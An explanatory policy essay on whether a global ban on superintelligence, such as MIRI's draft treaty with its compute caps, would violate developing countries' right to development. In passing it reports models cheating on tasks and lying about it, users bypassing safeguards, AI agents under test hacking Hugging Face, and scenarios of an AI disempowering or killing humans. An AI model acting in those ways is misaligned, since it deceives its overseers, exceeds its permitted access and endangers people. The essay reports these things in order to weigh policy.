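# Would a global ban on superintelligence violate developing countries' right to AI development?

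## The claim that every country has a right to develop AI

A global ban on superintelligence would prohibit every country from building AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such ban is in force. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit based in the United States, want governments to adopt one and keep it until developers know how to build such systems safely. China and many developing countries hold that every country should be able to build and use AI, and they treat access to it as a matter of development. Whether a ban would violate such a right depends on what the right is, who holds it, and how far the law lets governments limit it.

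No treaty contains an explicit "right to AI development". Governments and organisations that assert one base it on older rights, chiefly the right to share in the benefits of science and the right to development, which is the right of every person and all peoples to take part in development and benefit from it. Diplomats use "capacity-building" to mean helping developing countries gain the computing power, skills, data and institutions they need to build, use and govern AI.

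### The right to development

The idea of a human right to development came from Africa. The Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye proposed it in 1972, and African states wrote it into their regional human rights charter in 1981. The UN General Assembly adopted a worldwide version, the *Declaration on the Right to Development*, in 1986. According to the international lawyer Subedi's introductory note for the UN's legal library, also titled *Declaration on the Right to Development*, 146 states voted for the declaration, only the United States voted against it, and eight states abstained, including Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom.

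Who holds the right was one of the most contentious points in drafting the Declaration. Mussi (2026) recounts in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* that the richer countries of the Global North thought of human rights as belonging to individuals, while the developing countries of the Global South wanted a collective right. The compromise gave the right to "every human person and all peoples". That phrase doesn't mention states, but the Declaration elsewhere gives them a right and a duty to make development policy for their populations, and Subedi thinks the text can be read as making them right-holders too. Still, a government that invokes the right is mostly speaking on behalf of its people, so it has to show what they would lose under a ban, and an appeal to national standing alone is a weak argument.

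The Declaration is not legally binding, but the African Charter binds the states that joined it. Mussi calls it the only treaty that recognises the right, though Subedi also lists an article of the Arab Charter on Human Rights. In 2009 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied the African Charter to Kenya's removal of the Endorois people from their ancestral land. It held that the right has a procedural and a substantive part, and that breaching either violates the right. On that reasoning, a people could object to a ban they had no part in making, even if it did them no economic harm. However, the Charter binds only African states, and the case concerned a government's treatment of a community inside its own borders.

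Developing countries have pressed for years for a binding worldwide treaty on the right to development. In July 2023 Zamir Akram of Pakistan, who chaired the UN working group on the right, submitted a complete text, *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023). It needs twenty ratifications to enter into force, and states have not yet agreed on a final text to ratify. In 2025 the chair of the UN's expert body on the right told delegates that the draft was under negotiation in New York (*Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development*, 2025). A UN transcript of that body's thirteenth session shows that its members have since discussed the draft chapter by chapter. At the Declaration's fortieth-anniversary meeting in September 2026, China's representative, Sun Lei, was still calling for work on a convention to advance, the state news agency Xinhua reported (Zhang,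 2026, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*). Mussi expects that negotiations could drag on.

If states adopted the current draft, both sides of the argument over superintelligence could find support in it. Under Article 14, coercing a state, in breach of international law, into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights violates the right to development. A country sanctioned for refusing to join a ban would surely cite that article. Article 24 would require states to ensure that their decisions "do not compromise the ability of present and future generations" to realise the same right, and anyone who believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction would say that building it compromises that ability. The draft also allows only those limits on the right that follow directly from lawful limits on other human rights, so assessing a limit would still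 require consulting the treaties already in force.

### The right to share in the benefits of science

The most useful of those treaties here is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966. China has ratified it. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, signed it but never ratified it, and so is not bound by it.

Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, holds in *General comment No. 25* (2020) that this right includes taking part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction, not only receiving what other people invent. The committee rejects a division between scientists who produce and a public that consumes. It also says that people should have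 access to "the most advanced, up-to-date and generally accepted and verifiable science available". A developing country can therefore make a good argument that selling its people finished AI services from abroad, or offering them last year's technology, does not fully meet the obligation.

Article 4 of the covenant, however, lets governments limit the right without violating it if the limit meets three conditions. The limit must have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this last condition to mean that governments must leave the right's minimum core intact and keep the limit proportionate to its aim. They must choose the least restrictive measure that would reasonably achieve the aim, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

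States could give a ban on superintelligence a legal basis by writing it into a treaty and into their own statutes. Preventing a catastrophe serves the general welfare if the danger is real. People will disagree about whether a ban is proportionate. Those who think licensing and testing would prevent the same disaster will say that a ban goes too far. Others will answer that no gentler measure works, because nobody can safely test a system more capable than its testers. This disagreement is about a technical question, which the covenant cannot settle.

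The Committee's comments suggest which kinds of ban would be easiest to defend. Governments may restrict applications of science to keep products safe, but a restriction on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification". A rule against deploying an uncontrollable system would therefore be far easier to defend than a rule about what researchers may investigate. The Committee also presumes strongly against backward steps, including legal changes that reduce international collaboration in science. If a government cannot avoid such a step, it must keep the measure only as long as necessary and ensure that it does not disproportionately harm disadvantaged groups. A ban with a workable way of ending it is therefore easier to defend than a permanent one.

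### Equal rights, equal opportunities, or help

The covenant and the 1986 Declaration predate modern AI, so the specific claim about AI has to come from newer documents. The three most important ones differ in wording more than summaries tend to show.

The boldest version of this claim is in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its central claim is that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of their size, power or system of government. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative is one government's proposal and is not binding.

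The phrase "equal rights" can mean that every country has a right to develop AI and that this right is the same for all, or only that whatever one country may do, the others may do too. A ban that applied to every country, including the United States and China, would violate equal rights in the first sense, at least if the right covers every kind of AI, but would be consistent with the second. Chip export controls violate equal rights in both senses because they single out particular countries.

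The next text has much wider support. China introduced the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as resolution 78/311, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It replaces the "equal rights" of the year before with "equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment, decommissioning and use" of AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". Even that phrase is in the preamble rather than the numbered paragraphs. In those, the Assembly encourages and calls upon states to share knowledge, finance training and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of the technology can refuse. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI, which is a significant gap because a superintelligence would have obvious military uses. A ban that applied to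 every country would leave their opportunities equal, so the wording gives a country little basis for objecting to one. It gives a much stronger basis for objecting to a ban that exempts the countries already ahead.

By July 2025 the language had changed again. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not state that countries have a right to develop AI. It calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones by building infrastructure and joint laboratories with them, running training programmes and creating shared datasets, so that the Global South is "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The plan lists "ensuring safety and controllability" among its principles, alongside respect for national sovereignty, and proposes managing AI by categories and tiers of risk. This does not show that China has dropped the stronger claim. According to Zhang,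 Sun said at the September 2026 meeting that all countries have an equal right to pursue economic and social development. He raised AI as a challenge for states to address together.

### The case for access

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that developing countries set up in 1995 to do policy research for them, makes the fullest argument for treating AI as a development right. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, delivered to governments in Geneva in July 2026, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Most developing countries cannot build or govern AI themselves, and the South Centre worries that they may end up depending on systems bought from foreign companies and trained on those countries' data. It argues that providing access would not solve this, since access "without building the capability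 to use it does not amount to inclusion".

*AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a research paper that the Centre published but that gives only its author's views, reports that investment in AI has passed 1.5 trillion dollars and is concentrated in a handful of large economies. It also reports that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23 per cent in low-income ones, and that closing this gap by 2030 would cost an estimated 2.6 to 2.8 trillion dollars. Danish fears that without deliberate policy, poorer countries will end up supplying data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. A government facing that prospect has reason to distrust any new rule about who may build what, even a well-meant one, regardless of who proposes it.

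The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) calls for technology transfer without intellectual property barriers or "restrictive end-use requirements" that impede local adaptation. In Geneva, the Centre also asked for a global fund for AI infrastructure, support for open-source AI, a role for developing countries in setting safety approaches, and "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation. Some of these requests are hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban, because a ban would apply the same rule everywhere and end-use conditions are one obvious way to enforce it.

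The South Centre illustrates the benefits of AI with tools for maternal care on remote Pacific islands, tuberculosis screening on mobile devices in India, and voice-based diagnosis in Indigenous languages in Peru. None of these needs anything close to superintelligence. The Centre also accepts that governments should ban some AI. It says systems for sensitive public decisions, such as criminal justice or welfare, should be "strictly regulated or prohibited" if they cannot comply with human rights law, and it wants a binding global baseline for accountability. So even strong advocates of access grant that a prohibition can be compatible with the right to development. Their case against a superintelligence ban would have to be about how much it covers, whether it is fair, and whether it might lock in dependence.

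### Whose claim is it?

China has taken the lead in this cause. On the day it published the Action Plan, it also proposed an intergovernmental World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. A year later, in July 2026, President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, and that Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He also called for international safety standards in the same speech. At the end of October, China's UN mission and the UN human rights office co-organised another anniversary event for the 1986 Declaration. China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026) reported that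 Sun used the event to call for more cooperation on technology transfer and said that "without development, there would be no human rights to speak of".

Sceptics have plenty of evidence for their objection that all this is chiefly about chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, the month of the Initiative. The language about monopolies and coercive measures closely fits those controls. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that when resolution 78/311 passed, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution calls for.

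But it shows only that China gains from the claim. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors, the United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Few of those sponsors have any stake in whether Chinese companies can buy American chips. The right to development is also older than the dispute, and African governments gave it legal force before the UN did. Zhang reported that Burundi, speaking for the African Group at the September meeting, asked for the right's "meaningful operationalization".

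The reply has a weak point, because the 140 states sponsored the text about equal opportunities, and their sponsorship can't be cited as support for China's stronger wording, "equal rights to develop and use AI". A complaint about export controls also doesn't automatically apply to a ban. Export controls leave the United States free to build what it denies to others, while a real ban would stop American companies too.

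### Do these texts reach superintelligence?

The word "superintelligence" appears in none of the three AI texts. Their unqualified use of "AI" could be read as giving countries a right to develop every kind of AI, including kinds that nobody has built yet, but all three texts also contain conditions. In the 2023 Initiative, the Chinese ministry asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In resolution 78/311, the General Assembly stressed that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout their life cycle, from before design to decommissioning. The 2025 Action Plan includes a principle of controllability. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would fail all of these conditions, so it is hard to see how a country could use these texts to claim a right to it.

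None of the three texts prohibits a system that fails the conditions, and none specifies who should judge whether it does. A government could accept that AI must stay under human control and still insist that its own engineers will keep it under control, or that a foreign panel has no right to decide otherwise. But it could not easily cite these texts to claim a right to build superintelligence whether or not anyone can control it.

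## The case for a ban that binds every country

The Chinese and UN texts on AI do not prohibit superintelligence, and campaigners want governments to do so. On 22 October 2025 FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build such systems safely and keep them under control, and strong public support for going ahead.

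More than 800 people had signed the call for a prohibition by the day of its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. It also lists people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

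The Statement on Superintelligence exempts no country. It names no treaty, agency or penalty, and it doesn't specify which public has to agree. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but all the respondents were American. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could fairly ask whether its own citizens' consent would count.

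One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is accurate if developers can meet the proposal's two conditions. In Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both. If no one can meet them, the ban is permanent in practice, which makes it harder to defend under the covenant on economic and social rights.

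According to Mowshowitz, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that a worldwide ban would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of signing a statement of aims, but it is less useful to a government that needs the definitions to work out what it would lose.

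### Why MIRI wants no exceptions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a much more detailed case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes an example treaty. No government has adopted the treaty, and other designs are possible.

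The argument for a global ban begins with the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere. Its proponents expect humanity to survive most of the harm that AI might do, including large cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but not to recover from a system that could permanently disempower it. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

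Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to prevent this. A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not from code that engineers write line by line. No one can reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in a new situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve, such as users still being able to get models to bypass their safeguards, and models cheating on tasks and lying about it. They acknowledge that they do not defend the claim in full, but think it is enough that success is far from guaranteed.

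Events since then have helped their case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as FLI recounts on the page that carries Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. The hack is good evidence that developers sometimes lose control of existing systems, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence after decades of further research.

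The case for including every country rests on how fast others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates, from late 2025, are for reaching the existing frontier, and the paper gives no firm date for superintelligence itself.

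The next developer of a dangerous model might well be in the Global South. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that companies could train dangerous models in data centres there, and that developers in India and Singapore already had the skills to make published models riskier. Trust between states is also a problem. MIRI's *Summary* describes the race as a coordination problem in which no state gains from a machine that goes rogue, but each fears falling behind its rivals. An exempt country would give the others a reason to keep racing and give companies somewhere to move.

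Three of the questions about a ban are empirical, even if nobody can safely run the decisive experiment: whether superintelligence would be lethal, whether anyone can make it safe, and how quickly others would catch up. Two others are moral: how much risk of extinction some people may impose on others, and whether avoiding that risk is worth giving up useful AI, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sacrifice. A government could accept all their factual claims and still weigh the risk against the sacrifice differently.

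Their argument, if it works, supports only a ban on any country building superintelligence. The treaty they propose would also hold every country to the same limits on much smaller systems, and those limits need their own justification.

### A risk that poorer countries did not choose

MIRI argues mainly on security grounds, but a supporter of the right to development can reach a similar conclusion. Extinction would end development, and a lesser catastrophe could undo decades of it. People in poorer countries would bear that risk without having chosen it, and most of the profit from taking it would go elsewhere.

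Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make this argument most directly. They say mass deaths in the Global South would be "particularly unjust" if caused by a technology that richer countries developed and mainly benefit from. They add that many communities there have traditions of caring for future generations, which extinction would violate.

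They also explain why a poorer country cannot protect itself alone. Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and the data centres running the system may be abroad. When they wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. If domestic law cannot protect people, only rules that apply to the developers can, which is probably the best reason for a government that cares about development to want an international limit.

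Abungu and colleagues worry about more than AI that escapes control. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Even if such systems followed instructions, companies might bring outsourced IT and telemarketing work home and automate it, and poorer countries would lose the advantage that cheap labour gives them. Governments in countries with weak courts could use the same systems for surveillance and repression. Much of this could still happen under a ban on superintelligence, because less capable systems could do it. Abungu and colleagues do not call for a ban. They recommend expert study groups, national policies and coalitions of countries that put pressure on the leading companies and Western governments.

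Others go further. In September 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that tracks how companies affect human rights, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The Centre has also publicised a joint call in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. That moratorium would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, so it would stop work well short of superintelligence.

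The argument from imposed risk is awkward for supporters of a ban, because a treaty written in Washington and Beijing would also burden people who had no part in choosing it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warn that making poorer countries fight for a voice will lead to "deep suspicion" and weak support for whatever is agreed.

They also describe how such countries have changed global rules before. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, India and its allies insisted that rich countries cut emissions first, and the final agreement reflects this. Such an exemption would not work for superintelligence because, on MIRI's account, a single exempt developer could kill everyone, while one more country's emissions add only a little to climate change. Poorer countries could still ask for different treatment over who pays for a ban and who receives help.

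### How far experts disagree

The case for a ban depends on the danger being real, and the best-known estimates of that danger are now old. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. Bengio said 20 per cent that year, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent. All these figures are personal judgements, given in answer to slightly different questions.

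The evidence from 2026 is what people in the field have asked for. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown, and his competitors Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly backed him (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*). The Montreal researcher David Krueger thought a slowdown was far too little and said it would not avert disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

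People who sign letters are not a random sample, so none of this shows what a typical researcher believes. It does show that the worry is common among those building the systems. But wanting the means to slow down is a much weaker position than wanting a ban. A government in a poorer country may also notice that a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could keep those companies in the lead.

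### Is this a rich country's worry?

Some critics see talk of extinction as a luxury that distracts from the harm AI is doing now, and there is plenty of that harm. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, list mass surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and data centres that deplete water in drought-affected regions. They note that the damage often falls hardest on the most vulnerable.

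The same list, however, includes biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic", so concern about these risks is evidently compatible with concern about the others on the list. The concern is also not limited to rich countries. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reported that the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa unveiled the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. Its signatories wanted governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, and they named mass unemployment and human rights violations among the dangers. Former presidents and ministers from countries including Colombia and Argentina backed it, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Red lines are a narrower request than a ban on superintelligence, though, so the call's supporters do not necessarily support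 a ban.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns staff and money. Abungu and colleagues note that AI expertise and funds are scarce in most of these countries while "other priorities are endless". If a ministry has five AI specialists and must assign three to treaty reporting, it will do less about data protection. Richer countries could prevent that by paying for compliance.

### How large would the risk have to be?

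Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is plainly unacceptable. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. The comparison supports strict rules, but most governments with nuclear industries license reactors rather than ban them. MIRI answers that licensing works only if somebody knows what a safe design looks like, and that nobody, including regulators, knows this for superintelligence.

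As a rough calculation, let *p* be the chance of extinction if companies build superintelligence now, *q* the chance if they build it after a halt of *T* years, and *N* the number of people alive. The halt saves (*p* − *q*) × *N* lives on average. Counting only lives, it is worthwhile if superintelligence would have saved fewer than (*p* − *q*) × *N* / *T* people in each year of the delay.

Suppose that a 20-year halt cuts the risk of superintelligence killing everyone from 10 per cent to 5. With eight billion people alive, the halt saves 400 million lives on average, so it would be a mistake only if superintelligence would otherwise save more than 20 million lives a year over that period. If the halt cuts the risk by only one percentage point, the threshold falls to 4 million a year. These risk figures are illustrative, and counting future generations would make the case for waiting much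 stronger.

How much a halt would reduce the risk matters more than how large the risk is. A halt during which nobody learned to build superintelligence safely would only postpone the danger. The legal test also requires comparing a ban with the next most restrictive measure, such as licensing, rather than with doing nothing. A poor country has more preventable deaths and so more to lose from a delay in useful technology, but a ban that left alone the medical tools that the South Centre praises would harm such a country much less.

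### What governments said in September 2026

World leaders discussed these dangers at length at the UN General Assembly, but few came close to proposing a ban. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

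The next day President Trump, who called AI "super intelligence", told the Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling it. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's President Lula condemned technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. France's President Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit them. None of the leaders quoted in the article asked for a prohibition. MIRI's plan needs the United States and China to lead it, so US opposition was a bigger obstacle to a universal ban at the time than any developing country's claim to AI.

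FLI welcomed the speeches but wanted action, and its chief executive, Aguirre, asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them. He also asked countries to make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable, to shut companies that don't comply out of their markets, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A country with a large market, such as India, could threaten exclusion effectively, but one with a small market would need to act with its neighbours.

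US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to outlaw superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. Governments have since continued to ask for safety and access together. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), published on 9 November, commits its signatories to advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all".

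## What a ban would stop a developing country from doing

Leaving China aside, no developing country is close to building superintelligence. In April, India's largest model trained from scratch scored 18 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

A treaty that prohibited only superintelligence would therefore restrict these countries very little today. They would lose the option of building it in the distant future, along with any benefits they might have gained from a safe superintelligence built elsewhere. But some of the limits that MIRI's draft sets on smaller systems would apply to models that developing countries are already building.

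### Why the draft limits smaller models

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, regardless of how much computing went into training it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and if the model is dangerous, finding out afterwards may be too late. Developers can estimate the amount of computing in advance, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. Computing is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

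Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to produce a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. MIRI therefore set its cap far below the leading models of 2025, although it did not think those models posed the danger the cap is meant to prevent. So even by MIRI's account, a country that accepted the cap would give up some models that do not pose this danger, as a margin for error.

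A limit on computing power alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match today's models with a hundredth of the computing power. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold by itself. If this progress continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if it were possible. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

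### The draft's rules

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No government can plausibly claim to need such a system for development. But under the same article, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build one, even a ministry that only wants a better Swahili chatbot.

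Article IV sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI says would cost around a million dollars.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. The draft counts any training of a model made before the treaty as post-training.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance from US and Chinese inspectors. The developer has to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its code and training data, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

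Below 10²² FLOP, developers don't have to ask anyone.

Article V would require any group of linked AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Each government would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster in its territory, and would then have to update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move small clusters into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is especially onerous, because cloud customers already work that way, but it would be harder for a university with a slow or unreliable connection.

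Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading training across scattered computers, on better ways to make AI chips, and on designs for faster or more efficient chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part.

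The exemptions are fairly broad. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical staff could also exempt training runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other purposes they consider safe, even if those runs exceed the cap. Adapting a model to a local language isn't a listed exemption, but a country could ask for one.

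Scher and colleagues kept the draft's 10²⁴, 10²² and 16-chip limits in the version they presented at a conference in 2026, and MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats all four figures. They call the numbers best guesses, which negotiators could revise.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists looser training caps, of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At the threefold rate, raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ is equivalent to about two years of progress in algorithms, which is a rough measure of the safety margin lost. A government could start with that comparison if it wanted to argue that MIRI's cap is stricter than necessary and therefore fails the covenant's test for lawful limits.

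### Which models would be legal?

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

| Training run | FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
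|---|---|---|
| New model, 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| New model, 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Existing model, 70 billion parameters, adapted with 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | Prohibited |
| New model, 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |

A university could train the smallest of these in under five days on 16 H100s, if the chips run as efficiently as the draft assumes. It could do so without telling anyone outside the country.

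The ban's compute limit would have prohibited the training run that produced Latam-GPT, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated the project with institutions across Latin America. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on regional text. Florez (2026), who led this further training, reports in *Latam GPT* that it used 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter over the limit, and took six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips at a cost of about $360,000.

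The team could have sought approval for a much bigger job. Florez estimates that training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days and $1.2 million. This would use almost seven times as much computing but stay below the cap for new models. The lower limit exists to prevent large modifications of old models, many of which are already above the cap. Llama is one of them. Florez gives its training data as about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

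The team could also have complied without much trouble. It trained the released model on about 297 billion tokens, according to Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, and cutting about a fifth of them would have brought the run under the limit. It could also have adapted a smaller model. Training one with 31 billion parameters on the same text would take about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would be allowed with approval.

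India's largest model would also be legal, with approval. Its developer, Sarvam AI, trained it on 12 trillion tokens. The model has about 105 billion parameters, but only 10.3 billion are active for any one token, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, and the amount of computing depends on the active ones. Training therefore took about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding any later training. The company would have little room to grow, however, because a successor with 14 billion active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would be just over the cap.

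The hardware rule would also affect these projects. CENIA planned to train later versions of Latam-GPT on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Even if only half of that money went on chips, it would buy about 70 H100s at the 2025 price. The university could keep using the machine, but Chile would have to declare it and let inspectors monitor what it does.

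### How much would poorer countries lose?

Many of the barriers to using AI in poorer countries are unrelated to a ban. Danish's figures show that most people in low-income countries are still offline. Many homes and schools also lack reliable electricity or cannot afford devices and subscriptions. Governments could reduce all of these barriers without anyone training a larger model.

Existing models can do a lot for people who have access to them. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of Google's Gemini tutor. Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened gaps within the class. Google was testing its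 own product, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university. Still, MIRI's draft would let schools in Sierra Leone keep using the Gemini tutor.

Under a ban, developing countries would probably not get a much better model, and that would be a real loss. *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) compares Latam-GPT with newer open models. On a Spanish-language reasoning test, Llama 3.1 scored 61.5 and Google's Gemma 4, which is about two years newer and less than half the size, scored 82.9. Smaller models are generally cheaper to run, so Latin American users got a better model for less money, and others paid to train it. A ban in 2024 would have left them with Llama. Under MIRI's draft, such improvements would slow sharply or stop, possibly for decades.

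The same tests suggest that if Latam-GPT's own training run had been forbidden, the region would have lost less than the model's supporters might expect. On questions about Latin American food, geography and traditions, it got 39.5 per cent right, against 37.6 for the Llama model it was adapted from. On the reasoning test, its score fell almost 16 points, to 45.8, because training on new text can erase old abilities. Araujo thinks the regional data may be worth more than the model, since developers can let any model look up local facts when it answers a question. That involves no training, so the draft's training limits would not affect it.

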